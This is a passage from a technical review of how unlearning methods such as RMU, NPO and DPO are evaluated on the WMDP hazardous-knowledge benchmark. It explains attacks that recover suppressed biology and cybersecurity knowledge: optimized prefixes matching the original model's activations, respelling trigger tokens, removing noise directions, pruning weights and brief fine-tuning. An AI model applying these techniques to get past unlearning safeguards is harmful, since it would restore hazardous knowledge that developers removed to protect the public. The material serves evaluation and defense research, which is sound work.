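The vector $e_i$ encodes which token is at position $i$. The first factor measures how much the activations change when that token changes, and the second measures how much the loss changes when the activations change. The developer fixes $c\,\mathbf{u}$ before unlearning, so only the error depends on the tokens. Dang and colleagues conclude that the gradient is close to zero for every token.

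This would make the ranking in a GCG step close to arbitrary, and the sampled candidates would all have nearly the same loss when the attacker then ran the model on them.

The argument has a gap. A small error can still change quickly from one token to the next, so a small error doesn't guarantee a small gradient. A small gradient would not by itself defeat GCG either, because GCG only ranks the candidates, and a tiny but accurate gradient ranks them as well as a large one. The explanation holds only if the remaining variation is also unrelated to the answer.

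The evidence for the explanation is indirect. Dang and colleagues found that RMU's activations on hazardous text aligned more closely with $\mathbf{u}$ as they increased $c$. As evidence of the effect on GCG itself, they cite the test on Yi-34B, which is the result they set out to explain. If that test used CUT, their derivation doesn't directly apply, because CUT's target still changes with the text. A large $c$ could still have had a similar effect, because later layers rescale the activations they receive, and a large constant part would make the rest small after rescaling.

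Dang and colleagues present the gradient problem as a strength of RMU, which in their view erases knowledge and keeps it from resurfacing. But a search with no useful gradient would fail even if the weights still encoded the answer, so their explanation weakens the case that RMU removed the knowledge.

### Noise that follows a trigger word

To see what RMU does to each token, Łucki and colleagues gave a WMDP biology question to the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and compared the activations of all the tokens at the last edited layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. From position 23, which held the first fragment of a word about infection, nearly all the tokens had a similarity above 0.8 to one another, except a few that only mark the chat format. The tokens before that position looked quite different.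 The original model showed no such break.

With RMU, therefore, tokens carry no noise until a trigger word appears, and every token carries it from then on. This corrects Dang and colleagues' assumption that all the tokens of a hazardous text are noisy from the start.

A suffix can't change how the model processes the trigger in the question, because a language model computes each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it. The suffix can only try to counteract the noise in later tokens.

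Harmless questions can also set off the noise. When Łucki and colleagues asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the model began with sensible advice about washing hands. It then misspelled "sanitizer", continued with meaningless sentences and ended in numbered fragments. Questions about viruses and pathogens had the same effect. They suggest a feedback loop, in which a mildly suspicious word leads the model to write others like it, and each adds more noise.

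They then tried prefilling, an attack in which the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's reply along with the question. They gave the RMU model the beginnings of correct answers, of various lengths, but it continued with nonsense every time.

This result shows what is wrong with rewarding a fixed opening phrase. Suppose that a full answer consists of the opening $y^\star$ and the remainder $z$. Its probability is then

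$$p(y^\star, z \mid x) = p(y^\star \mid x)\; p(z \mid x, y^\star).$$

GCG's loss, $-\log p(y^\star \mid x)$, contains only the first factor. This is enough against refusal training because a model that has begun to comply usually continues, so the second factor is already high. In the RMU model, the second factor is close to zero. Prefilling the opening matches the best outcome GCG could achieve with this loss, and the model still doesn't produce the rest of the answer. Łucki and colleagues conclude that a straightforward use of GCG is "doomed to fail".

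They ran the prefilling test without an optimized string, though, and some string might suppress the noise and so raise both factors. But the loss measures only how likely the opening is, and a string can make the opening more likely without making the model able to continue.

On Yi-34B, the search failed to elicit even the opening, since neither of the printed replies begins with the target phrase. An uninformative gradient may explain this failure, and the persistent noise suggests that the opening would have been useless anyway.

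If a few words trigger the noise, disguising them should prevent it. Łucki and colleagues first inserted stray characters at regular intervals in the WMDP questions, which hardly changed the RMU model's score. They then used the model's activations to find the tokens that carried the noise, and altered the spelling of only those tokens. On these altered questions, the RMU model scored within 2.2 percentage points of the original model. The altered spellings added no information about biology and the weights stayed the same, so the RMU model must still have encoded most of the knowledge.

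They also measured the RMU model's perplexity on answers that the original model had written. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a text. With normal spelling, the RMU model's perplexity was about 1,600 times the original model's, but with the altered spelling it was only about 16 times.

### What the failed attack could support in 2024

Li and colleagues tested one attack on two prompts. In the paper, they call the result "a signal towards the resilience of CUT". On the project's website, they make a stronger claim from the same experiment, that "even jailbreaking fails to elicit hazardous information".

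If an attack works on a share $s$ of all questions, the chance that it fails on two randomly chosen ones is $(1-s)^2$. For an attack that works on three quarters of the questions, this is about 6%, so failures on two prompts are not enough to rule it out at the usual 5% level.

The larger problem is the choice of comparison, which more prompts would not have fixed. GCG's success on the original model showed that it could overcome a refusal. To interpret its failure on the unlearned model, we would also need to know whether it can succeed on a model that certainly has the knowledge but hides it behind noise.

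Łucki and colleagues discuss ECO (embedding-corrupted prompts), a method in which a separate detector looks for hazardous prompts and adds noise to their input vectors. The language model's own weights don't change, so it loses no knowledge. ECO still does better on WMDP than the methods they tested, although they don't count it as unlearning. Plain GCG might well fail against ECO for similar reasons, but that failure wouldn't show that the knowledge had been removed.

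Li and colleagues' second piece of evidence came from linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the correct option from a model's activations. They trained probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half, at every layer. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which the group took as a sign that CUT does more than superficially hide the knowledge. But a probe can only find what the model has computed. CUT, like RMU, changes only three layers. If those layers replace the activations with noise, later layers may never compute the answer, even when the weights they would use for it are intact.

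A third test, however, suggested that the knowledge had survived. Li and colleagues applied CUT to another model, Mistral-7B, and then fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text, which restored its performance on the cybersecurity questions. The paper is inconsistent about which text they used. According to the description of the experiment, it was the retain set, which covers harmless subjects such as databases and operating systems, but according to the caption of the results, it was the forget set. The recovery would be good evidence that the knowledge had survived only if they used the retain set.

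The GCG test did support the narrower conclusion that someone who applied the standard, unmodified attack to this model would probably have got nonsense, at least on similar prompts. That result is somewhat useful to a company whose customers can't run the search themselves.

### Attacks designed for the defense

Researchers had already met this problem with adversarial examples, which are inputs, often images, altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. Defenses against them often withstood existing attacks but failed against attacks designed specifically for them. In 2017, for instance, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. One recurring reason for such failures is gradient masking, in which the defense disrupts the gradient that the attack follows but leaves the underlying weakness in place. Dang and colleagues describe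 a very similar effect in RMU.

That work showed that a defense needs an adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows how the defense works and changes the attack to get around it. Łucki and colleagues apply this to unlearning, and warn that noise-based methods can look misleadingly good against standard GCG. For RMU, their analysis suggests placing the optimized text before the trigger word, where it can still influence how the model processes that word, and using a loss that rewards noise-free activations instead of a fixed phrase.

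Designing such an attack takes access to the model's weights, and Li and colleagues proposed unlearning for companies that don't give their customers such access. This limits what the attack can show about what a customer could do. It can still test whether unlearning removed the knowledge, because removal is a claim about the weights. The GCG test on Yi-34B also used the weights.

A failed adaptive attack would not prove removal either, since a more skilled attacker might still succeed. But it would be better evidence of removal than the failure on Yi-34B, where the attack was designed to overcome refusals, not noise. Łucki and colleagues later made both changes to GCG, and the prefix they found recovered much of the biology accuracy lost to RMU.

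## A prefix that restores the original model's activations

In September 2024, Łucki and colleagues presented enhanced GCG, a version of GCG adapted to unlearning. The study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* the next year. Like GCG, the method swaps tokens in a string to lower a loss. But it puts the string before the question, to keep the noise from starting, and the loss falls as the activations get closer to the original model's.

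### Matching activations instead of forcing a phrase

The approach comes from work on refusal training. *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) found that strongly trained models such as Llama-2 often wrote the agreeable opening that an attack was optimized to produce and then refused, so an attack could fail even with a loss close to zero. Sometimes the search put part of the opening into the prompt, and the model repeated it.

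To address this, they fine-tuned a copy of the model until it complied with harmful requests, then used the copy as a teacher, searching for a prompt that made the unaltered model match its output probabilities or its activations. A model with the same activations as the copy is processing the request as a compliant model would, so it should keep complying after the first few words.

With unlearning, the original model can serve as the teacher. In simplified form, enhanced GCG looks for a prefix $a$ that minimizes

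$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{t \in T_i}\left\lVert M_\theta(t \mid a \,\Vert\, x_i) - M_{\text{ref}}(t \mid a \,\Vert\, x_i)\right\rVert_2^2.$$

There are $N$ questions $x_i$, and $T_i$ is the set of tokens at which the attacker compares the two models. $M_\theta(t \mid a \,\Vert\, x_i)$ is the unlearned model's activation vector for token $t$ when the input is the prefix $a$ followed by the question $x_i$, and $M_{\text{ref}}$ is the corresponding vector in the original model. The formula omits some details, including a separate term for the opening words of the reply, which the group took from the original model's answer.

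This is nearly the same expression as RMU's retain term. RMU changes the weights $\theta$ to lower the distance on harmless text, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the prefix to lower the distance on hazardous questions. In effect, the attacker is looking for a prefix that makes the model treat a hazardous question as if it were harmless.

There is a good reason to expect this loss to work against RMU. RMU changes only three early layers, so the unlearned and original models have all the later layers in common. If $g$ is the computation up to the last edited layer and $f$ is the rest, the two models compute

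$$f\left(g_\theta(a \,\Vert\, x)\right) \quad\text{and}\quad f\left(g_{\text{ref}}(a \,\Vert\, x)\right).$$

If a prefix made the two inner terms equal for every token, the unlearned model would answer exactly as the original model does with the same prefix. A real prefix only brings the two terms closer together. NPO and DPO can change every layer, so a match at an early layer wouldn't guarantee the same output from models unlearned with either method.

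Łucki and colleagues also made two changes to the loss for RMU only, because its noise persists once a trigger word appears. They compared the activations over the question as well as the reply, and gave more weight to the earlier tokens.

In Thompson and Sklar's method, the teacher reads the request without the attack string, so its activations stay fixed throughout the search. For all the models, enhanced GCG has the original model read the prefix too, so the target moves whenever the prefix changes. This comparison is fairer because any prefix alters the activations even in an unedited model, and the loss should measure only the difference that unlearning made. The risk is that both models drift away from normal behavior together, since a prefix that made both ignore the question would also have a low loss. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge the drift but found that the moving target worked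 much better.

The new loss also gives the search a better gradient. Dang and colleagues derive the gradient as the product of a token's effect on the activations at the edited layer and the effect of those activations on the loss. When the loss rewards a phrase, the second factor depends on all the later layers, which are processing noise, but when the loss is a distance between activations, this factor is proportional to $M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}}$ and follows the line between the noise and the activations the attacker wants. The first factor doesn't depend on the choice of loss. Since the search succeeded, that factor probably carried more information than Dang and colleagues assumed, at least for tokens placed before the trigger word.

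### Six questions for the search, the whole set for the score

The group attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B: the public RMU model, and the NPO and DPO models they had trained. They optimized each prefix on six WMDP questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model answered incorrectly. They put the prefix in front of every question in the set and scored the most probable letter, as before. Without a prefix, the original model scores 64.4% on the biology questions.

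| Model | Without prefix (%) | With prefix (%) | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 53.9 | 0.70 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 46.0 | 0.47 |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9 | 49.0 | 0.58 |

For RMU, the recovery fraction is $(53.9-29.9)/(64.4-29.9)$, or about 0.70. The 24-point gain is roughly 305 more correct answers out of 1,273.

The scored set appears to include the six questions used in the search, but they could raise the score by at most half a point. The search used neither the answers nor the original model's activations for the other questions. This is the prefix's main advantage over the suffixes of Yuan and colleagues, which were optimized with a loss that directly rewarded the forgotten answers.

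The group may also have picked the best of many prefixes. They describe 24 that they optimized on the RMU model, with a wide range of scores. If all 24 prefixes had been equally good and their scores had differed only by chance, picking the highest would have added about three points at most, so selection can't explain a gain of 24 points. The best prefix is also the one that matters to a developer, since an attacker would keep it and discard the others.

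Łucki and colleagues don't report one control, the original model's accuracy with the prefix in front of the questions. The prefix also changes the original model's activations, which are the target, so even a perfect match would only bring the unlearned model up to that accuracy. If the prefix lowered the original model's accuracy to a hypothetical 60%, the recovery fraction for RMU would be 0.80 instead of 0.70. If the prefix raised it, for instance by making the model attend more closely to the question's format, 0.70 would be too high.

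The results for RMU are also a lower bound on what the weights still encode. In the same study, methods that change more than the prompt, namely fine-tuning the model and removing certain directions from its activations, restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. A high score with a prefix also doesn't mean that the model can hold a useful conversation, since some prefixes produced fluent but wrong answers.

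### Who could run this attack

The search needs the weights of both models, because it computes gradients in the unlearned model and compares its activations with those of the original. As with the suffixes of Yuan and colleagues, an outsider has little reason to run it, since anyone who has the original model can ask it the question directly. Łucki and colleagues mention that an attacker could replace the original with a version of the unlearned model fine-tuned to undo the edit, but an attacker with that version already has the knowledge. Enhanced GCG is therefore mainly a test for developers and auditors, who can obtain both models and want to know what the edit did.

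The group didn't report whether a prefix optimized on one pair of open models also works on another company's unlearned model. But the altered spellings, which they chose using Zephyr-7B's activations, also raised the accuracy of an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, by up to 29%.

### The cybersecurity questions

On the cybersecurity questions, the prefix raised the RMU model's accuracy from 27.7% to 35.3%, compared with 42.6% for the original model. That is a recovery fraction of 0.51. Accuracy rose from 32.7% to 37.0% for NPO (a fraction of 0.43) and from 33.5% to 36.7% for DPO (0.35).

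These figures are less informative because there was little to recover. The original model's accuracy on these questions, corrected for guessing, is about 23%, compared with 53% in biology. RMU lowered the cybersecurity score by only 14.9 points, and DPO by only 9.1. A two-point error in the score under attack, about twice its standard error, would therefore change the recovery fraction by 0.13 for RMU and 0.22 for DPO.

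Łucki and colleagues used DPO to train one model to refuse questions about cybersecurity and another to refuse questions about biology. In their benchmark runs, the two models scored 33.7% and 33.5% on the cybersecurity questions, so training on biology lowered the cybersecurity score about as much as training on cybersecurity did. Part of the loss is probably a general reaction to technical multiple-choice questions, and a prefix that undid this reaction would raise the score without uncovering anything specific to cybersecurity.

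### Dependence on the chat format

Zephyr-7B is a chat model trained on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. A researcher can put these markers around a WMDP question or leave them out, in which case the model continues the text. The original model does about equally well either way, scoring 63.5% with the markers and 64.4% without them.

Łucki and colleagues found several prefixes that worked well on the attacked models in one format but not in the other. In the most extreme case, the same prefix gave 51.4% accuracy with the chat format and 31.2% without it. They don't name the model, but 51.4% is also their best result for RMU in the chat format. If that result came from the same prefix, the prefix recovered 62% of the lost accuracy with the chat format and about 4% without it.

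They had run into the same problem during training. An early DPO model trained only on examples in the chat format scored 28.7% in that format and 46.8% without it. A model trained only on examples without the chat format had the reverse problem, scoring 61.7% in the chat format and 45.9% without it. They therefore trained the final DPO and NPO models with a random half of the examples in the chat format.

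The group suggests that language models keep different behaviors in separate compartments and use one or another depending on the setting. They compare this to trojans, in which someone trains a model to misbehave only when a certain trigger appears. Whatever the mechanism, a low score may not mean that a model has lost the knowledge being tested. The early DPO model would have seemed to have lost its biology knowledge if tested only in the chat format, but leaving out a few markers restored about half of the lost accuracy without any search.

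The format also matters when interpreting a failed attack, since a researcher who tried the extreme string only without the chat format would have concluded that it had almost no effect. The table gives the recovery fractions for enhanced GCG in both formats, calculated from the accuracies that Łucki and colleagues report. Each fraction uses the original model's score in the same format.

| Questions | Format | RMU | NPO | DPO |
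|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | without chat markers | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Biology | with chat markers | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Cybersecurity | without chat markers | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Cybersecurity | with chat markers | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

### Whether unlearning resembles refusal training

Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods "are not different from safety training" and point to several weaknesses that the two share. One is that a single string can restore answers to many questions. The others concern changes to the weights and activations.

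The prefix results support this for RMU, which gave no more protection against the attack than refusal training did. In all four rows of the table, the attack restored a larger share of the lost accuracy in the RMU model than in the refusal-trained one, although the difference in the last row is too small to mean much. The altered spellings suggest the same, since they also got more correct answers from the NPO and DPO models.

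The comparison is limited because the group adapted the loss to RMU in two ways but used the general version for DPO. A search adapted to DPO might have recovered more from the refusal-trained model.

The refusal-trained model was also unusual because the group trained it on thousands of multiple-choice questions about the subjects of the test, with one of 80 refusals as the preferred reply to each hazardous question. Ordinary refusal training covers all kinds of harmful requests and would probably have lowered the biology score much less. RMU was no harder to undo than this narrow refusal training, but it may still be harder to undo than the kind that companies normally use.

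Both methods suppress knowledge, but at different stages of the computation. Łucki and colleagues applied the model's final conversion to the activations of earlier layers, much as Schwinn and colleagues had done with the Harry Potter model, and checked which answer letter scored highest. At the best layer, accuracy was 31.8% for RMU, 38.6% for NPO and 48.2% for DPO (the paper's text gives 56% for DPO). The DPO model, which was trained to refuse, apparently still works out many of the answers in its middle layers and suppresses them later. In the RMU model, the noise leaves almost nothing to read from the activations, but the prefix recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the model must still be able to compute the answers.

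This difference affects how much work an attacker has to do. Against ordinary refusal training, it is often enough to search for a prompt that makes the model begin its reply agreeably, whereas the search that worked against RMU's noise used the original model's activations as its target. A company that keeps both models private may therefore gain some protection, but making the search harder protects less than removing the knowledge would.

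### Whether NPO goes deeper

Łucki and colleagues make an exception for NPO, which they say "shows signs of deep unlearning" because it consistently withstood their attacks better than RMU or DPO. They suggest that methods related to gradient ascent may be a promising way to remove knowledge from the weights.

NPO did not consistently resist prompt attacks better than DPO. It did better only on the biology questions without the chat format, where the attacked NPO model scored 46.0% and the attacked DPO model 49.0%, each with a standard error of about 1.4 points. With the chat format, NPO scored 49.4% and DPO 47.8%. On the cybersecurity questions, the attack restored a larger share of the lost accuracy in the NPO model than in the DPO model in both formats. These differences are too small to rank the two methods, especially since another run of the search would have found other prefixes.

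NPO's advantage over RMU is larger, at least in biology without the chat format. But the attack on RMU benefited from the adapted loss and from later layers that the edit hadn't changed, so NPO's lower recovery fraction may show that the attack suited NPO less well. Later work found the reverse order. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, used the same attack and recovered far more from an NPO model than from the public RMU model. And in Łucki and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples fully restored the accuracy of all three models, which would be hard to explain if NPO had removed the knowledge.

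*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) also tested NPO on Zephyr-7B and reports that plain NPO lost much of its effect under enhanced GCG. To find out why, the researchers compared the NPO model's output probabilities under attack with the original model's, token by token, and found very little difference on the first few tokens of the reply. They link this to "shallow alignment", a known weakness of refusal training. The parallel is loose, because that term usually means that safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens, whereas here those tokens had changed too little. The finding helps explain the WMDP scores. WMDP is scored only on the first token of the reply, so an attack can raise the score just by bringing that token back into line with the original model.

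The same work tried to strengthen NPO by making the unlearning hold for nearby weights too. If $\ell_f(\theta)$ is the loss on the forget set, its two most successful variants against the prefix replace this loss with

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho}\ \ell_f(\theta + \delta) \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[\ell_f(\theta + \delta)\right],$$

where $\delta$ is a small change to the weights. The first version guards against the worst change within the distance $\rho$, and the second averages over random changes. Enhanced GCG had no effect on either model. Both had already lost a lot of general ability, with MMLU scores of 42% and 41% compared with about 58% for unedited Zephyr-7B. This damage can't be the whole explanation, since plain NPO had a similar score (44%) and was still vulnerable. The researchers did not adapt the attack to their defense, however, and the first trial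 of GCG against RMU showed how misleading such a failure can be.

In a wider comparison, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting models with enhanced GCG. It found that NPO and similar methods do resist the attack better than RMU, but suggests that this is because they damaged the model's ability to generate text, leaving less for the prefix to recover.

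Their other measurements fit this explanation. The NPO model scored 46% on MMLU and the RMU model 60%. When they removed the answer options and let the models write freely, the NPO model answered one question by repeating the same fragment of text. RMU mostly changed the model's ranking of the four answer letters, whereas NPO lowered all four scores to similarly low values. Fan and colleagues read this as broad suppression. We would not expect this pattern if NPO had selectively removed the facts behind the right answers.

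Damage of this kind may be hard to reverse with a prompt, and in that sense NPO may change the model more deeply. A developer who only wants the model to stop answering may not care much why it stops. But a model that has lost some of its ability to write may give wrong answers about biology even if its weights still encode that knowledge.

The results for refusal-based methods in the same comparison make resistance even harder to interpret. ELM, which trains the model to answer as it would if prompted to act as a novice, barely resisted the prefix. IDK+AP trains the model to reply to hazardous questions with phrases such as "I don't know" and to answer other questions normally. Its effect survived the attack almost unchanged, although the model lost much of its general ability. IDK+AP trains refusal without targeting the underlying knowledge, so if it can withstand enhanced GCG, NPO's partial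 resistance is weak evidence that NPO removed any knowledge.

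## What changing the weights or activations recovers

The prefix that Łucki and colleagues found did not recover about 30% of the biology accuracy that the RMU model had lost, or about half of what the NPO model had lost. Either unlearning had removed that part of the knowledge, or the search had failed to find a string that would bring it out. Tampering attacks help to decide between these explanations because they can change a model in ways that no string of tokens can. If they restore the missing answers without teaching them to the model, the knowledge was still there and the search had missed it.

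### Removing the noise from the activations

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, describe a few days' work on the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, done before enhanced GCG existed. They gave the original and the RMU model the same $N$ hazardous prompts and averaged the difference between their activations at the last token. They then removed that direction from the RMU model's activations while it answered:

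$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(M_\theta(x_i) - M_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\right), \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length 1, and $\mathbf{h}$ is any activation vector in the RMU model. The second formula removes the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that points along $\mathbf{r}$. They removed two such directions, one for biology and one for cybersecurity, and recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity.

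Some of the knowledge didn't come back, so they concluded that RMU works at two levels. At the shallow level it floods the activations with noise, and at a deeper level it keeps the knowledge inaccessible even after the noise is gone. They suggested that RMU had turned neurons that once helped with the answers into sources of noise, but their tests were inconclusive.

In biology, a more flexible attack recovered the missing 29%, so that knowledge had not been removed. When Łucki and colleagues used a single direction for all layers, the RMU model scored 54.2%, a recovery fraction of 0.70, which agrees with the earlier result. When they computed a separate direction for each layer, the model scored 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%.

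RMU's training objective pushes the activations towards one fixed vector. Deleting that vector's direction led to full recovery, so the rest of the activations must still have carried what the later layers needed. This means RMU had added noise on top of the original computation without replacing it.

In another attack, the group deleted weights that mattered on hazardous text but not on MMLU by setting them to zero. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its biology score to 54.0%. This is especially good evidence of suppression, since deleting weights seems unlikely to teach a model any biology.

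The table compares these attacks with the prefix. Its values are recovery fractions on the biology questions, calculated from the accuracies that Łucki and colleagues report. The last row refers to a fine-tuning experiment described below.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized prefix | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Deleting selected weights | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
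| Removing one direction per layer | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set texts | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

On the NPO model, the prefix recovered slightly more than removing directions did and clearly more than deleting weights did. Both tampering attacks rely on a small, separable part of the model doing the suppressing. RMU confines the suppression to such a part, but NPO may spread the change more widely.

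### Fine-tuning on text without the answers

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on ten harmless texts from the retain set, which doesn't overlap with the forget set. Accuracy rose to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for DPO and 52.7% for NPO, while MMLU scores fell by less than two points. Five hazardous texts from the forget set had similar effects on RMU and DPO (62.4% and 57.3%) and a smaller one on NPO (47.4%). Because the harmless texts worked about as well as the hazardous ones, the models probably weren't learning the answers from the texts.

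*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of reversal with small sets of loosely related data. In one example, training on public medical articles led an unlearned model to give harmful information again. But medical articles are closer to the target than Wikipedia is, and could have supplied some of the content.

A small experiment in 2026 used training data further from biology: GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. Training on it raised an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 28.1% to 69.5% on the WMDP biology questions. The original model scored 73.2%, so the recovery fraction was 0.92, the same as for the ten biology texts on Zephyr-7B.

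The other models in that experiment gave less clear results. An NPO model rose from 26.8% to 49.3%, a fraction of 0.48, but still wrote incoherent text. A model unlearned by gradient difference, which is gradient ascent with a retain term, rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, and its MMLU score rose from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had ruined this model's general ability, and the training seems to have repaired it along with the model's biology knowledge. The refusal-based method IDK+AP, which had also withstood enhanced GCG, gained only 5 points.

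### The attacker that RMU was meant for

Nathaniel Li, first author on the WMDP paper, replied below Arditi and Chughtai's note that they had tested a broader set of adversaries than his group mainly had in mind. His group was thinking mainly of customers who can fine-tune a model through a company's interface but never receive the weights. The company can apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, and the customer can then only send prompts. Li wrote that the paper had examined only probing and GCG for this reason.

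Li also wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning, and thought "circuit breaking" might be a better name. That term comes from later work that extended RMU to other kinds of harm. Another comment from the WMDP side said the original paper had already acknowledged, and shown in an experiment, that an attacker with access to the weights could undo the edit.

The defense Li describes depends on whether the company unlearns before or after customers fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning on ten harmless texts is enough to undo RMU, so customers who fine-tune after unlearning could easily get around it. If the company unlearns last, the results above don't show that a customer could get the knowledge back. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that RMU was meant for this narrower case, but argue that protection against tampering matters more as powerful models with public weights spread.

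### Eight methods against eleven attacks

Łucki and colleagues attacked three models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, by Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues, covers 65. The group made 64 of these by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saving eight versions of the model at even intervals during each training run. Another group had published the remaining model. Che and colleagues tried to raise each model's WMDP biology score with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks.

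The eight methods include RMU, ELM and gradient difference. RMU+LAT trains RMU while an adversary perturbs the activations. RepNoise makes the activations on hazardous text resemble random noise. Representation rerouting (RR) makes those activations perpendicular to their original direction, and PB&J projects them to harm performance on the forget set as much as possible. TAR (tamper attack resistance) trains the model against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes it.

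Two of the prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, use gradients. BEAST builds a string from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and PAIR uses a second language model to write and revise the text. The fifth attack is a short introduction that the researchers wrote by hand. Their tampering attacks perturb the input vectors or the activations of one layer, delete weights, or fine-tune the model in one of three ways. They count perturbing the input vectors as tampering, although it is an input-space attack as this report has used the term so far.

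All the attacks were universal, since a string optimized for one question might simply force the right letter.

The table gives the biology accuracies in percent for the best version of each model, with recovery fractions calculated from them. The original model scores 70%.

| Method | Unlearned | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovery by prompt | Recovery by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
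| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| RMU+LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

No prompt attack recovered more than 30% of what a model had lost, while tampering recovered at least 70% from every model except TAR. RR would look almost perfect in a test that used only prompts, since it also kept nearly all of its general ability. TAR resisted tampering but could barely hold a conversation. It scored 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of longer answers, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

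Che and colleagues also attacked the original model, a control that was missing from the test of enhanced GCG. The best prompt attack raised the original model's score from 70% to 75%. With 75% as the ceiling, the fraction of RMU's lost score that prompt attacks recover falls from 0.18 to 0.16. The correction is small here but not negligible for an attack that gains only a few points.

Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering, but not all of the fine-tuning results are evidence of suppression. Some runs used WMDP's forget set and may have taught the models the answers again. One run largely avoided this problem by making a single update to the weights, based on 64 texts from the retain set. It raised the scores of six of the eight models by more than 25 points, which is over half of the lost accuracy. The models are very unlikely to have learned so many answers from one update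 on harmless papers.

According to the abstract, 16 steps of fine-tuning are enough to undo the best unlearning methods. The group's list of runs includes some with up to 50 steps and 400 texts, so the best scores may not all have come from the shorter runs. The result from a single update still supports the claim that a little fine-tuning is enough.

### How much the prompt attacks missed

The gap between prompts and tampering in this comparison is partly due to weak prompt attacks. Che and colleagues report 10 to 50 gradient computations for GCG, so at most 50 steps, whereas the unsuccessful search on Yi-34B ran for 2,500. They also didn't adapt the attacks to any particular unlearning method. Enhanced GCG, which is adapted in this way, recovered 70% of the lost accuracy from an RMU model, compared with 18% here. The two RMU models differ, but a better search would probably have narrowed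 the gap.

Tests with simple prompts can also be misleading about which methods are safe. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tested eight methods on three model families and describes RMU and TAR as robust. ELM was vulnerable, reaching 57.3% accuracy when the question included Hindi filler text. Che and colleagues also found ELM the easiest to attack with prompts. But RMU is not robust to an optimized prefix or to training on a few harmless texts.

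Tampering also took much less compute. In Che and colleagues' experiments, GCG used thousands of forward passes on each model, while fine-tuning needed at most 16 by their count. An auditor who has the weights has little reason to spend hours on a prompt search before trying fine-tuning.

### Predicting prompt attacks that nobody has tried

A company that never releases its weights may still care about tampering results if they help it foresee new prompt attacks. Che and colleagues tested whether tampering results do this. For each of the 65 models, they compared the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as prompting on 64 models.

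They then repeated the comparison with a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Only team members affiliated with the institute knew how the attack worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat the attack on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning therefore gives a fairly reliable upper estimate of what a prompt can recover, though the five exceptions show that it isn't a strict bound.

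However, it is often a very loose upper estimate. For PB&J, fine-tuning gained 33 points and the best prompt gained only one. A company that saw only the fine-tuning result would learn little about the risk from its customers.

Milder tampering predicted vulnerability to prompts more closely. Models that regained more accuracy after weights were deleted or after fine-tuning on Wikipedia also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts, including the institute's attack. The group then fitted a linear model to predict the success of the best prompt attack on each model from the results of a few other attacks. They always tested it on an unlearning method left out of the fit. With four predictors, adding tampering results raised the correlation between predicted and actual success ($r$) from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering results did not consistently help predict the average success of prompt attacks.

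The gain is probably modest because the success rates of the prompt attacks correlate strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97, so the known prompt attacks already predict a held-out one quite well. Che and colleagues point out that a real future attack might resemble the existing ones much less, and tampering results could then be more useful. They can't test this with their data, and all their models derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

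Predictions were weaker on a different set of questions. The group checked whether tampering results explained anything about performance on the institute's own biology test that a model's ordinary WMDP score didn't. They found only weak correlations, except for tampering by deleting weights or by fine-tuning on Wikipedia.

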